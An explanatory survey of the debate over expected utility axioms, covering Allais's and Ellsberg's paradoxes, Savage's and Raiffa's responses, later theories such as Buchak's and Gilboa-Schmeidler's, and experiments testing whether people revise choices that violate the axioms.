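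A survey of the debate, *The Sure Thing Principle* (1982), concludes that the principle is acceptable only if suitably qualified. One obvious qualification is that the choice must not affect which state occurs, as it did for the student deciding whether to study. That condition holds here, because choosing a gamble does not affect the draw. Allais's defender therefore has to claim that what tickets 12 to 100 pay matters to the decision even though they pay the same under both options. This claim has some merit, because ticket 1 is the only ticket that pays nothing in Gamble 2 but one of ninety in Gamble 4.

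### Why the old preference disappeared

Broome doubts that people can become rational just by learning what rationality requires. Someone may believe that she ought to have consistent preferences but not know how to reason her way to them. In Broome's account, reasoning starts from attitudes a person already has and produces a new one, but it cannot remove an attitude. In *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020) reconstruct Savage's change of mind in four stages and ask whether it escapes this difficulty.

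Savage immediately prefers Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. He then looks at the ticket table and finds that he prefers Gamble 3 if one of tickets 1 to 11 is drawn and is indifferent otherwise. From these attitudes, and his belief that one of those eleven tickets might be drawn, he concludes that he prefers Gamble 3. This contradicts his original preference, which disappears without further reasoning. Savage had described a similar change that occurred when he noticed that his preferences ran in a circle. On inspection, he wrote, at least one of them was "not a preference at all, at any rate not any more".

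Savage never uses the belief that rationality requires P2 in this process. His premises are his own preferences about the tickets, and the step from them to the conclusion simply seems right to him. This helps explain how the argument could persuade someone who had begun to doubt the axiom. The reconstruction is plausible, but it rests on a short passage written for publication, and the claim that the old preference disappeared automatically is taken from what Savage wrote about circular preferences.

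It also leaves open why Savage gave up his preference for Gamble 4 rather than his new preference for Gamble 3. He reached the new preference by reasoning, but he started from a preference about tickets 1 to 11 that was as immediate as his original answer. Dietrich and colleagues find no ordinary mistake in that original answer. Savage knew all the prizes and probabilities, and there is no sign that he miscalculated or acted against his better judgement. They conclude that he trusted the new preference because he approved of the ticket table as a way to view the problem. His theory describes every decision with a table of this kind, in which acts have consequences in different states, so he naturally trusted the table. But that gives a critic of the theory no reason to trust the table.

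The car radio example does not settle the matter. Dietrich and colleagues observe that the difference between a 90% and an 89% chance of nothing feels smaller than the difference between 1% and zero, just as $93.85 feels smaller next to the price of a car. Savage does not explain why the second way of looking at the difference is correct. For the radio, it is correct because $93.85 will buy the same other things whether or not the man has just bought a car. The gambles are comparable only if tickets 12 to 100 are as irrelevant as the price of the car, which Allais denied.

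Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, makes a broader criticism. When experiments showed people breaking Savage's postulates, his defenders replied that the postulates describe how people should choose, not how they do. Shafer argues that even this normative case depends heavily on assumptions that experiments have refuted. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) explains that he rejects the idea that people have ready-made probabilities and utilities, and thinks they have to construct them. To value a new car, for instance, a buyer has to consider whether she might lose her licence or become too ill to drive, and decide how many such possibilities to include. For Shafer, an expected utility calculation is an argument by analogy to a gambler's choice in a game of pure chance, and the analogy is convincing for some decisions but not others.

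If Shafer is right, Savage may have had no settled preference between Gambles 3 and 4 for the ticket table to reveal. On this view, he constructed one preference over lunch and another with the table, and the second needs a better defence than having come later. But the paradox is hard to square with Shafer's view, because Allais's gambles are already games of pure chance, so the analogy should fit them perfectly.

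### Why Allais did not change his mind

Mongin shows that Allais meant the paradox as an argument about how a rational person may choose, although economists now usually present it as a discovery about how people behave. At the Paris conference, nearly everyone agreed that expected utility theory did not describe real behaviour well. Samuelson called it "rather insignificant" for that purpose and defended it only as a guide to rational choice. Allais replied that the question was whether a rational man should follow the theory, and that "the problem lies here and nowhere else". Heukelom instead reads Allais as treating every axiom as an empirical claim that observations could refute. The conference record supports Mongin's reading, because Allais would have had little reason to refute a description that his opponents had already abandoned.

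Allais thought that rationality under risk required only three things: a consistent ranking of the options, the use of objective probabilities where they exist, and a preference for gambles that improve the chances of better prizes. These requirements do not imply that a rational person must maximize expected utility. Since his opponents could reply that his definition was as arbitrary as theirs, he also proposed studying how people whom everyone considers rational choose. He claimed that some very prudent people among them would choose Gambles 1 and 4.

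Allais gave two reasons for such choices. First, people value certainty, which only Gamble 1 offers. Second, the chances in a gamble can complement each other, so an 11% chance of a prize may be worth more or less depending on what the other 89% brings. Samuelson had come to believe that prizes cannot be complements if a person receives only one of them. Allais answered that this describes the situation after the draw, whereas a person choosing beforehand faces the whole combination of chances.

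Morlat's example at the conference shows that certainty is not essential. The first choice is between A and B, and the second is between C and D.

| | Guillotine | 1,000 francs | 2,000 francs | 1,000,000 francs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 49% | 50% | 0 |
| B | 2% | 48% | 0 | 50% |
| C | 49% | 1% | 50% | 0 |
| D | 50% | 0 | 0 | 50% |

Morlat reported that many reasonable people prefer A to B but D to C. The risk of death seems nearly the same in C and D, so they may as well try for the million. Yet the same change, replacing a 48% chance of 1,000 francs with a 48% chance of the guillotine, turns A into C and B into D. The pattern is the same as in Allais's gambles, although no option here is safe.

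Savage's ticket argument shows that someone who accepts the sure-thing principle must change one of the answers. Allais rejected that principle, so the argument does not answer his point about the whole combination of chances. Savage's change of mind also gave Allais little reason to change his own, since Allais already believed that rational people differ in how prudent they are. But Allais's own test has a weakness, because someone has to decide who the rational people are. He sent a questionnaire to decision theorists and gave a shorter one to members of his Paris seminar. About 46% of those whose answers he analysed violated expected utility on the paradox, but people who know decision theory are not necessarily rational.

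Mongin also distinguishes the conclusion that a rational person may violate expected utility from the stronger conclusion that some rational people would be wrong to follow it. Allais did not always distinguish the two. His reasons support the weaker conclusion, which was enough to answer Samuelson's claim that the axioms follow from the idea of rationality. Supporting the stronger one would require showing that a prudent person's considered rules of conduct allow only Gambles 1 and 4.

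### The long delay

Allais published the paradox in 1953, but for about 25 years most theorists considered it a curiosity. They were not surprised that real people break the axioms, and they could cite Savage's reply to anyone who thought rational people might. Psychologists who studied decisions in the 1950s mostly tried to measure utility rather than test single axioms, and Ward Edwards, the most prominent of them, dismissed Allais's questionnaire as unusable. Allais turned to other work and did not publish the questionnaire's results until 1979.

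Critics also had no developed theory to replace expected utility until 1979. That year, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky used a version of the paradox to motivate prospect theory, their account of how people actually choose. Rank-dependent utility and other rivals followed, and the paradox became standard evidence that expected utility describes people's choices poorly.

The success of prospect theory did little to support Allais's original claim that a rational person can violate expected utility. Kahneman and Tversky, who made the paradox famous, thought that departures from expected utility must lead to "normatively unacceptable consequences", and that people normally correct them once they notice. They therefore agreed with Savage about what a rational person should do. Experiments in which people read Savage's argument and then reconsidered their answers had given mixed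 results, but most economists stopped pursuing that question.

### Risk-weighted utility

The philosopher Lara Buchak revived the claim about rationality in her 2013 book *Risk and Rationality*. Her theory has the same mathematical form as Quiggin's rank-dependent utility, but she offers it as an account of rational choice. Buchak's risk function, r, expresses how much weight a person gives to each possible improvement in a gamble's outcome. If r(p) = p, where p is the chance of doing at least that well, the rule is ordinary expected utility. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) gives the example of a bet with an even chance of losing 100 or winning 200. Its expected value is 50, but for someone whose risk function is r(p) = p², it is worth −100 + 0.25 × 300 = −25, so she turns it down.

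The same risk function can produce Savage's original answers. Let nothing, $500,000 and $2,500,000 have utilities of 0, 10 and 20. Gamble 1 is worth 10 and Gamble 2 is worth 0.99² × 10 + 0.1² × 10 = 9.901, so the agent chooses Gamble 1. Gamble 3 is worth 0.11² × 10 = 0.121 and Gamble 4 is worth 0.1² × 20 = 0.2, so the agent chooses Gamble 4. Buchak holds that rational people can have different risk functions, much as they can have different tastes. If so, Savage's original answers were not a mistake, though he was free to adopt an attitude to risk that fits the sure-thing principle.

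Some critics reply that people who violate the principle can do badly in a series of choices. Others, including the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, keep expected utility and describe the outcomes more fully. Getting nothing after turning down a certain $500,000 may be worse than getting nothing when that was likely anyway. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) formalizes this idea and shows that the Allais answers violate the independence axiom if an outcome is just the money a person receives, but need not if it also includes what she would have received from the other option. However, recording the missed prize does not by itself justify different answers with Savage's tickets, because someone who gets nothing on ticket 1 has missed $500,000 in both choices.

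In 2017 the philosophers Johanna Thoma and Jonathan Weisberg raised a problem for Buchak's theory that resembles Shafer's point about the new car. People face many other risks, so even a guaranteed $500,000 leaves their future uncertain. Suppose that the person in the last example also has an even chance of good luck worth 100 in the rest of her life, whichever gamble she takes. Gamble 1 is now worth 35, Gamble 2 about 35.4, Gamble 3 about 25.6 and Gamble 4 26.1. She chooses Gambles 2 and 4, as someone who maximises expected utility might. The range of utilities for $2,500,000 at which she would give the Allais answers narrows from between 12.1 and 29.9 to between about 11.1 and 12.7. A defender of Buchak can choose different numbers or set the other risks aside, but then has to explain why a rational person should consider the gambles in isolation.

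*Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon* (2025) instead measures how far such choices are from satisfying the axiom. For one version of the paradox, it finds that changing the probabilities in the independence axiom by 0.02 is enough to make the axiom fit the choices that prospect theory predicts. When such a small adjustment works, an expected utility function comes close to describing the person's preferences. Someone who gives Allais's answers could therefore still be well served by expected utility as an approximation. Samuelson had regarded the theory that way before Savage persuaded him to accept it.

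## Experiments that show people the axiom they have broken

When Savage's answers conflicted with his axiom, he changed an answer, while Allais rejected the axiom. Since the 1960s, experimenters have put other people in Savage's position to see whether they would change their answers or reject the axiom. Most of the subjects were students, business executives or paid volunteers, and few were decision theorists, so the results are only indirect evidence about how experts respond to the same arguments.

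### Gilboa's test

In 2010 the economist Itzhak Gilboa proposed a definition of rationality that such experiments can apply. Behaviour is rational for a person if she would not want to change it after seeing it analysed. Dietrich and colleagues explain that Gilboa wants decision theorists to "preach" the classical theory. If listeners then want to change their choices, the theory has succeeded as a guide to choice, and their original choices were irrational by their own standards.

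The same behaviour can be irrational for one person and rational for another under this test. Savage's first answers were irrational for him, because he changed them, but rational for Allais, who knew Savage's argument and still defended them. Gilboa accepts this consequence. It is more awkward that a person who does not understand the analysis will probably keep her choice and so pass the test. The result may also depend on whose analysis she hears, since Allais had an argument too.

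### Arguments for and against the sure-thing principle

Kenneth MacCrimmon ran the pioneering experiment in 1968 with business executives. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, describe how he gave the executives decisions designed to make them break various axioms, discussed the violations with them, and let them change their answers. An executive who changed an answer may have come to accept the axiom, or may have been deferring to the person explaining it. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, criticise the early studies for this kind of guidance by the experimenter, small samples, and weak or missing incentives.

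In *Who accepts Savage's axiom?* (1974), the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky used written arguments instead of conversation. They gave 29 subjects a version of the Allais choices with imaginary money. Those who had broken the sure-thing principle then read an argument for obeying it, and those who had obeyed it read Allais's argument for breaking it. When everyone chose again, few changed their answers, and breaking the principle remained the most common pattern. The sample was too small to support firm conclusions, but for decades this was the main evidence that people reject the principle even when they understand it.

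Humphrey and Kruse repeated the test in 2024 with 147 volunteers from the University of Osnabrück, who could win real money.

| First answers | Argument they read | Then obeyed the principle | Then gave Allais's answers | Then broke it the opposite way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeyed the principle (87) | Allais's | 54 | 31 | 2 |
| Broke the principle (60) | Savage's | 32 | 19 | 9 |

Explaining both sides did not increase overall support for Savage's axiom, as the number of people breaking it went from 60 to 61. But Savage's argument changed the answers of 53% of those who read it, while Allais's changed the answers of only 36%. The total stayed level because more people started out obeying the axiom and therefore read Allais's argument.

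Of the 32 people who switched to obeying the principle after reading Savage's argument, half had first broken it in the direction opposite to Allais, taking the risk in the first choice and playing safe in the second. Nobody has offered a good reason for doing that. Among those who had started with Allais's answers, 16 switched and 17 kept their answers. Savage's argument therefore seems to work best on people who have no reason for what they did. This is uncertain, because no group repeated the choices without reading an argument, and people often answer the same question differently the second time.

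Some subjects might also have switched to please an experimenter who had just told them why they were wrong. That alone should have produced about the same rate of switching for both arguments, but the rates differed. Kruse also reports in a doctoral thesis that people who read both arguments switched about as often as people who read only the argument against their position.

### Second thoughts without a lecture

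An experimenter can reduce the pressure further by not mentioning the axiom. In 2006 Gijs van de Kuilen and Peter Wakker had people make Allais-type choices repeatedly. Choices moved towards expected utility when subjects could think again and see how their gambles turned out, but moved less when they could only think again. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (Herweg, Hippel and colleagues, 2026) reviews several studies in which people revisited earlier choices, and reports that reconsidering generally made them more consistent with the theory.

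Such changes are hard to interpret. Someone who sees many gambles play out may start to care about average winnings, which would bring her choices closer to expected utility without making her any more convinced of the independence axiom. Nielsen and Rehbeck also object that if a subject never learns which rule connects her choices, a researcher can see that she changed her answer but has little basis for saying that she prefers the second one.

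Daniel Benjamin, Mark Fontana and Miles Kimball surveyed people about imaginary retirement investments, asking for the same decision in different forms, such as a single lottery and a two-stage lottery. They then showed people their conflicting answers and explained the conflict, without stating the axiom they had broken. On average, people revised their answers in the direction that the independence axiom requires. This is some of the better evidence for Savage's side, although no money depended on the answers.

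### Choosing a rule before breaking it

Nielsen and Rehbeck wanted people to judge the axioms before learning that they had broken any. Their main experiment had three stages and 110 subjects, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University.

In the first stage, subjects saw rules illustrated with coloured circles that stood for unknown lotteries. For each rule, they decided whether to let it choose for them or to choose for themselves. If a subject accepted transitivity, for example, and later picked A over B and B over C, the rule would pick A over C for her. Six of the rules were standard axioms and six were their opposites, such as a rule that would pick C over A in the same situation. In the second stage, subjects made 33 choices between lotteries, many taken from earlier studies in which people had broken the axioms. In the third, they saw each conflict between a rule they had accepted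 and their choices, and could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or do nothing. Any of these decisions could determine what they were paid.

Subjects accepted the standard axioms about 85% of the time and their opposites only about 10% of the time, so they were not just agreeing with whatever the experimenters offered. But accepting an axiom did not make them more likely to follow it. They broke axioms they had accepted in 30% of cases and axioms they had declined in 24%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

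Of the 468 conflicts with the standard axioms, subjects resolved 47% by changing their choices to fit the axiom and 13% by dropping the axiom. They left 37% in place and made some other change in the remaining 3%. When subjects resolved a conflict, they usually changed their choices, as Savage did. In a 2019 draft, Nielsen and Rehbeck concluded that "most" violations in their sample were mistakes. In the published paper, they say only that violations can be mistakes, which fits the results better because subjects corrected fewer than half of them.

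Tiredness may explain why subjects left some conflicts unresolved. They left 31% unresolved the first time they faced a conflict with a given axiom and 40% the last time. That increase could be chance, but the share rose from 33% to 65% in a version where subjects had more conflicts to work through and declining a rule cost a dollar.

### Which axioms people repair

The results differ widely between the six axioms, which the overall figures don't show. Two of the axioms need explaining. Under "irrelevant alternatives", someone who picks A from A, B and C must also pick A when only A and B are on offer. Under "branch independence", a choice between two lotteries must stay the same when a part they share is replaced with something else in both.

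| Axiom | Conflicts | Changed the choices | Dropped the axiom | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer when asked again | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Irrelevant alternatives | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Branch independence | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Stochastic dominance | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |

Subjects repaired breaches of transitivity about twice as often as breaches of independence. Stochastic dominance requires choosing a lottery if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every prize level, and a better chance of reaching some. At the start, 90% of subjects accepted this axiom, more than accepted any other, but surprisingly they repaired breaches of it least often.

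Nielsen and Rehbeck warn against ranking the axioms by these figures. They picked questions that would produce many violations, and violating one axiom may leave a person much worse off than violating another. Dominance, independence and branch independence also involve mixing lotteries, so subjects may have struggled to see their mistake. Branch independence is the axiom that Allais's choices break. Subjects changed their choice in 12 of the 22 conflicts with it and never dropped the axiom, but 22 cases from a single question are limited evidence.

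Comparing the standard axioms with their opposites is a better test, because some people will alter a choice to fit any rule they have accepted. If people find the standard axioms compelling, they should alter their choices to fit them more often than to fit the opposites. Bayle and colleagues reanalysed the data axiom by axiom and found a clear advantage over the opposite rule only for transitivity and irrelevant alternatives. Their new experiment on irrelevant alternatives, with 451 Americans, confirmed the original results for that axiom, though the effects were smaller.

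For some axioms, there may be too little data to show that people change choices that conflict with the axiom more often than choices that conflict with its opposite. Subjects changed their choices in 79% of conflicts with the rule about giving the same answer again and in 43% of conflicts with its opposite, but there were only seven conflicts of the second kind. For independence, the evidence against such a difference is stronger. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's online experiment on that axiom, 500 people changed their choices in 31% of 471 conflicts with independence and 31% of 216 conflicts with its opposite. Under the opposite rule, someone who prefers P to Q should prefer the mixture containing Q to the one containing P, which makes no sense as general advice. Three times as many people accepted independence as its opposite, so the axiom does appeal to people in the abstract. But their revisions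 are weak evidence that they find it compelling once it conflicts with a choice.

### Giving people a reason to break the rule

Critics argued that Nielsen and Rehbeck had made the axioms look too good. The absurd opposites may have made the real axioms more attractive, and subjects saw no reason why anyone might want to break one. Subjects who had declined an axiom also never got to reconsider it, although they were the most likely to have broken it on purpose.

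In an experiment at the University of Bonn, Herweg and colleagues instead left out the opposite rules, called the axioms "choice assistants", and let everyone revise every relevant decision, including those that did not conflict. They also displayed most of the lotteries so that subjects could compare what each would pay on the same draw.

| | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
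| Lottery 2 | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries give a 20% chance of €30. Lottery 1 gives a 62% chance of at least €9 and Lottery 2 gives 58%, so Lottery 1 stochastically dominates. But neither is better in every column, and someone who picks Lottery 1 has a 20% chance of getting nothing when she could have had €30. If her regret is the square of the euros she missed, her expected regret is about 195 with Lottery 1 and 122 with Lottery 2, so she has a reason to take Lottery 2 even though it is dominated. In an earlier experiment with the same pair at a third of the stakes, 42% of 90 people took Lottery 2.

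Herweg and colleagues classed a violation as a mistake if the subject finally accepted the axiom and obeyed it, and as intentional if she finally declined the axiom and still broke it. Among the 237 subjects in the main experiment, about 70% of the violations that fit either category were intentional. The share was 91% for branch independence, 73% for transitivity and 45% for stochastic dominance. Dominance therefore had the lowest share of intentional violations here, although it had done worst in Ohio. When the Bonn team listed each lottery's prizes in order, without showing which draws produced them, a separate group of 112 subjects never broke dominance.

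The method of counting makes these results look like stronger evidence against the axioms than they are. Subjects count as mistaken only if they change a choice, while someone who declines a rule, breaks it and then clicks through the last stage without thinking counts as breaking it intentionally. In about 71% of the supposedly intentional cases, the subject had declined the axiom at the start and never changed that answer. Subjects may also decline an axiom they agree with. Nielsen and Rehbeck point out that someone who agrees with a rule and expects to follow it anyway gains little by handing over the decision.

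When Herweg and colleagues counted only people who had accepted the axiom at the start, as Nielsen and Rehbeck had done, the share of violations classed as intentional fell to 63% for branch independence, 43% for transitivity and 13% for dominance. Much of the disagreement between the two experiments therefore comes from whose violations they counted. Neither method is neutral, because counting only those who accepted the axiom leaves out the people most likely to object to it, while counting everyone treats those people's inaction as an objection.

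### Broome's doubt

Gilboa's test relies on people being able to work out how to comply once they learn what rationality requires. Broome doubts that they can, and complains that many writers on rationality "seem to think that they have finished their job" once they have described its requirements. Dietrich and colleagues make the same complaint about Gilboa, who does not describe the reasoning by which someone who has heard a requirement explained would correct their choice.

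A person can learn from transitivity, as from the sure-thing principle, that her choices conflict, but not which one to change. In Ohio, subjects responded to 12% of their conflicts with transitivity by changing their choices but still breaking the axiom, or by changing their choices and dropping the axiom as well.

The subjects who accepted an axiom, saw that they had broken it and changed nothing also fit Broome's doubt, although some of them were probably just tired. Alternatively, as Gilboa, Andrew Postlewaite and David Schmeidler suggested in 2009, a person may want to follow a rule in general and still prefer to make an exception in a particular case, without giving up either preference. If so, Gilboa's own test gives no clear result for her, because she agrees with the analysis and does not wish to change her choice.

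In the online experiment, subjects who wanted to comply could ask for "choices that the rule would make for me". This avoided Broome's problem, but a person who defers to a rule has not reasoned as Savage did with his ticket table. Written arguments about the particular gambles, like Slovic and Tversky's, are closer to his reasoning than an abstract rule is, but subjects moved least towards the axiom in the experiments that used them.

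### What the subjects can tell us about experts

Decision theorists know the arguments on both sides before they face a choice like Allais's, and many have built their careers on one side. This could make them better judges of the axioms than students, or more stubborn. Savage's expertise did not stop him from breaking his own axiom when Allais gave him such a choice over lunch.

To make experiments more informative about what is rational, Mongin proposes that experimenters ask subjects for their reasons as well as their choices, use the reasons to identify the subjects who reflect well, and give special weight to the rules they endorse. A few of Allais's followers tried something similar in the 1970s. The difficulty is judging the reasons without already favouring one side.

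The online experiment included a rough measure of reflection, a test of questions with tempting wrong answers. When their choices conflicted with the independence axiom, people with below-average scores changed their choices 36% of the time and dropped the axiom 17% of the time. People with above-average scores changed their choices 27% of the time and dropped the axiom 30% of the time. The test does not measure knowledge of decision theory, and Nielsen and Rehbeck caution that the pattern is only a correlation. Still, the results don't support the idea that more reflective people are more likely to side with Savage.

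## Ellsberg's urns and what representation theorems persuaded people of

Allais stated the probabilities in his gambles, but in most decisions nobody knows them. Savage claimed in 1954 that a rational person still acts as if she had a definite probability for every event, such as the failure of a new business or the outbreak of a war. He supported this claim with a representation theorem. Ellsberg challenged the claim in 1961 with a thought experiment about bets on balls drawn from urns.

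### What Savage proved

Savage started from a person's preferences among acts, without assuming she had probabilities in mind. *Savage for dummies and experts* (Abdellaoui and Wakker, 2020) lists the six axioms he needed for acts with finitely many possible outcomes.

| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| P1 | She can rank any two acts, and her ranking is transitive. |
| P2 (the sure-thing principle) | Her ranking of two acts does not depend on outcomes they share. |
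| P3 | Improving an outcome in any event she takes seriously improves the act. |
| P4 | Which of two events she would rather bet on does not depend on the prize. |
| P5 | She is not indifferent between all outcomes. |
| P6 | If she prefers one act to another, she can divide the states into a finite number of events, each so unlikely that changing the outcome in any one of them would not reverse her preference. |

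Savage proved that, given P6, a person's preferences satisfy P1 to P5 exactly when some set of probabilities and utilities represents her as maximising expected utility. Only one set of probabilities does this, and an observer can infer it from her bets. For example, if she would rather win a prize if it rains than if it stays dry, she counts as thinking rain more likely.

P6, a technical axiom, requires infinitely many states, so the walker who considers only rain and dry weather does not satisfy it. She could satisfy it by adding an endless series of coin tosses to her description of the world, but nobody is irrational for having no preferences about such a series. Abdellaoui and Wakker prove a more general theorem that allows some finite sets of states. Anyone who relies on Savage's version has to add that a rational person could extend her preferences in this way.

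To conclude that people ought to maximise expected utility, Savage also needed the premise that a rational person must satisfy P1 to P5. As with any representation theorem, the proof does not support that premise.

### Ninety balls

Ellsberg's urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow, in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball, and each bet pays $100 or nothing.

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black | Yellow |
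|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $100 | 0 | 0 |
| Black | 0 | $100 | 0 |
| Red or yellow | $100 | 0 | $100 |
| Black or yellow | 0 | $100 | $100 |

Most of the people Ellsberg asked preferred a bet on red to a bet on black, and a bet on "black or yellow" to a bet on "red or yellow". Both times, they chose the bet with a known chance of winning (1/3 for red and 2/3 for black or yellow).

No set of probabilities fits these choices. Let r, b and y be the person's probabilities for red, black and yellow. If she prefers a bet on red to a bet on black, then r > b. If she prefers "black or yellow" to "red or yellow", then b + y > r + y, so b > r. Moscati and Zappia (2024), in *Between Worlds*, note that some people made the opposite choices, which no probabilities fit either, for the same reason. Both patterns violate the sure-thing principle, because the two bets in each pair pay the same if the ball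 is yellow.

Buchak's theory can explain Allais's choices but not these. With only two possible prizes, anyone who has definite probabilities and prefers more money will choose the bet that is more likely to win, whatever her attitude to risk. Explaining the choices therefore requires either dropping the assumption that she has a single probability for each colour or letting something besides money and probability matter to her. Ellsberg used the word "ambiguity" for situations where people have too little confidence in any one set of probabilities.

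### How experts responded

Savage had agreed that reflection could count against his axioms, so Ellsberg looked for reasonable people who understood the axioms and still wanted to violate them. He tried the bets on leading theorists. According to Moscati and Zappia, Samuelson and the economist Gérard Debreu obeyed the axioms. Howard Raiffa, a Harvard statistician, tended to violate them but felt guilty and corrected his choices. Marschak, Dalkey and Savage himself violated them and kept their answers. Marschak and Dalkey had been among the first to identify the independence axiom, so they probably understood what they were violating.

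This is Ellsberg's own account, and he had an interest in the result. But Zappia (2021), in *Leonard Savage, the Ellsberg Paradox, and the Debate on Subjective Probabilities*, found no denial by Savage in print or in the surviving letters. In March 1962 the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, Savage's closest ally, asked Savage whether he had read Ellsberg's claim that Savage had been inconsistent. Savage replied that there might be "a grain of truth" in what Ellsberg was trying to say, but that he found it very difficult to clear his own head on the subject.

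Savage wrote more about his own theory to William Fellner, a Yale economist who had reached conclusions similar to Ellsberg's. In May 1962 he told Fellner that Ellsberg's ideas were not a step forward for his normative purposes. In June 1963 he admitted that his own assumptions were "certainly unsatisfactory to me in certain ways", though almost the best he knew how to propose, and that he did not know how to build a mathematical theory on more realistic assumptions. When Fellner named the sure-thing principle as the arbitrary assumption, Savage answered that he trusted he "would not be blind to a better system" if one appeared.

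He raised similar doubts in his letters to de Finetti. In September 1961 he wrote that he could not give a precise probability for some serious events, such as total war in the near future. In 1964 he called it "somewhat exaggerated" to claim, as he and de Finetti had repeatedly done in a joint paper, that anyone who acts without definite probabilities risks unnecessary loss.

Zappia concludes that Savage was being cautious about method and did not reject the substance of Ellsberg's criticism. The letters to Fellner support this only in part, since Savage did reject Ellsberg's proposed replacement. He also had a practical reason to concede nothing in public, because he was trying to persuade sceptical statisticians to use definite probabilities. The counterexample seems to have lowered his confidence in his axioms without changing his position.

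Ellsberg's own view changed too. His 1961 article did not mention Allais, whose paper he had not yet read. After studying Allais's examples, he wrote in his 1962 thesis that he would previously have expected to accept Savage's postulates whenever the probabilities were known, but "Now I am not so sure." Zappia (2018), in *Rationality under uncertainty*, explains that Ellsberg had noticed that people may prefer certainty to risk for the same sort of reason that they prefer known chances to unknown ones. His new doubt was awkward for the decision rule he proposed in the thesis, which does not allow Allais's answers.

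### Raiffa's coin toss

Raiffa published a defence of Savage alongside Ellsberg's article in 1961. He combined the four bets into two options and let a fair coin decide which bet a person gets. With Option A, she gets "red" on heads and "black or yellow" on tails. With Option B, she gets "black" on heads and "red or yellow" on tails. Someone with the usual preferences prefers A's bet however the coin lands, so it seems she should prefer A. But whichever ball is drawn, the two options give her the same chance of winning.

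| Ball drawn | Option A wins on | Option B wins on |
|---|---|---|
| Red | heads | tails |
| Black | tails | heads |
| Yellow | tails | tails |

Whichever ball is drawn, she has a 50% chance of winning with either option, so she has no reason to prefer A. Raiffa concluded that her original preferences were a mistake. He reported that people who had been inclined to break the axioms obeyed them once he presented the problem differently.

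Ellsberg replied in his thesis that the coin removes the ambiguity that mattered in the original choice. The chance of winning a bet on black is unknown, but the chance of winning Option B is known because its two bets offset each other. If the urn contains few black balls, "black" does badly and "red or yellow" does well. A person can therefore be indifferent between the two options and still prefer red to black when she has to take one bet by itself. She rejects the disputed principle that preferring each part of A requires preferring A as a whole.

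This reply is consistent, but it leaves her in an awkward position if the coin lands before anyone draws the ball. She was indifferent between A and B before the toss, but if the coin lands heads, she faces a plain choice between red and black and wishes she had chosen A. *Randomize at your own Risk* notes that it is unknown whether people care if the coin toss or the draw comes first.

Most decision theorists sided with Raiffa at the time, but he had not persuaded everyone who heard both arguments. Fellner wrote to Savage in 1962 that many very intelligent people in his experiments still disliked unknown chances even when he explained both sides impartially. Slovic and Tversky later gave subjects written arguments about Ellsberg's bets as well as Allais's, and some subjects still avoided the unknown chances.

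### A theorem for the other side

Savage had said he would consider a better system if someone produced one. In 1961 Ellsberg offered a decision rule. It values an act by a weighted average of its expected utility under the person's best guess about the urn and its lowest expected utility under any guess she takes seriously. If her best guess is that black and yellow are equally common, and she gives that guess a weight of 1/4, a bet of $100 on black is worth about $8 to her and the same bet on red about $33. The rule fits the usual choices, but Ellsberg had no axioms for it. Moscati and Zappia suggest that the lack of axioms is probably why it did not catch on.

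In 1989 the Israeli economist David Schmeidler gave axioms for a related theory, which measures belief with weights that need not add up to one. Moscati and Zappia give the example of a patient who assigns a weight of 0.8 to an operation's success and 0.1 to its failure, leaving 0.1 unassigned. In Ellsberg's urn, a cautious person might give red a weight of 1/3, black and yellow 0 each, but "black or yellow" 2/3.

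Schmeidler kept the independence axiom only for acts that rise and fall together, meaning that no change of state makes one better and the other worse. A bet on black and a bet on yellow do not rise and fall together, so his weaker axiom allows a person to value a coin toss between them more than either bet. The coin toss gives a known 1/3 chance of winning, while the chance of winning either bet alone is unknown.

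In the same year, Gilboa and Schmeidler published a theory in which a person has a set of probability distributions instead of just one. For example, if one doctor tells a patient that an operation succeeds nine times in ten and another says five times in ten, the patient may keep both estimates. For each act, the person calculates the expected utility under every distribution in the set and takes the lowest. The person then chooses the act whose lowest expected utility is highest.

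For Ellsberg's urn, suppose the set includes every mixture of black and yellow balls, so the chance of black ranges from 0 to 2/3. For simplicity, utility in the table equals dollars.

| Bet | Lowest expected value | Highest expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Black | 0 | 66.7 |
| Red or yellow | 33.3 | 100 |
| Black or yellow | 66.7 | 66.7 |

She compares the lowest values, so she prefers red to black and "black or yellow" to "red or yellow", which are the usual choices. In Raiffa's argument, Options A and B both have a lowest value of 50, although the lowest values of Option B's two bets average only 16.7.

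Gilboa and Schmeidler replaced independence with two weaker conditions. The first applies independence only when the act mixed into both options pays the same in every state, because mixing in a constant payoff provides no hedge. The second requires that if an agent finds two acts equally good, she finds any mixture of them at least as good. They proved that these conditions, together with more standard axioms, hold exactly when her preferences can be represented as ranking acts by their lowest expected utility over some set of probability distributions. Critics of Savage could now support preferences that violated his axioms with a representation theorem, the same kind of support he had given for expected utility.

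### Did the theorem change minds?

The theorem alone cannot show that the dissenting preferences are rational, because a reader still has to find its axioms convincing. Savage's theorem had the same limit as a defense of expected utility. According to Zappia, Schmeidler himself started from unease about how Savage's approach treats missing information, not from a theorem, and the axioms came later. Savage died in 1971, so we can only guess whether he would have accepted this system as the better one.

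The theorem did make it respectable to model the view. Many economists built on it after 1990, and Zappia notes that the Nobel laureates Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent used the approach to study economic policy when the policymaker's model may be wrong. But most economists continued to treat Savage's theory as the standard of rationality, and no rival theory has won as much agreement. The historical studies do not name an expert who gave up Savage's axioms because of the new theorems.

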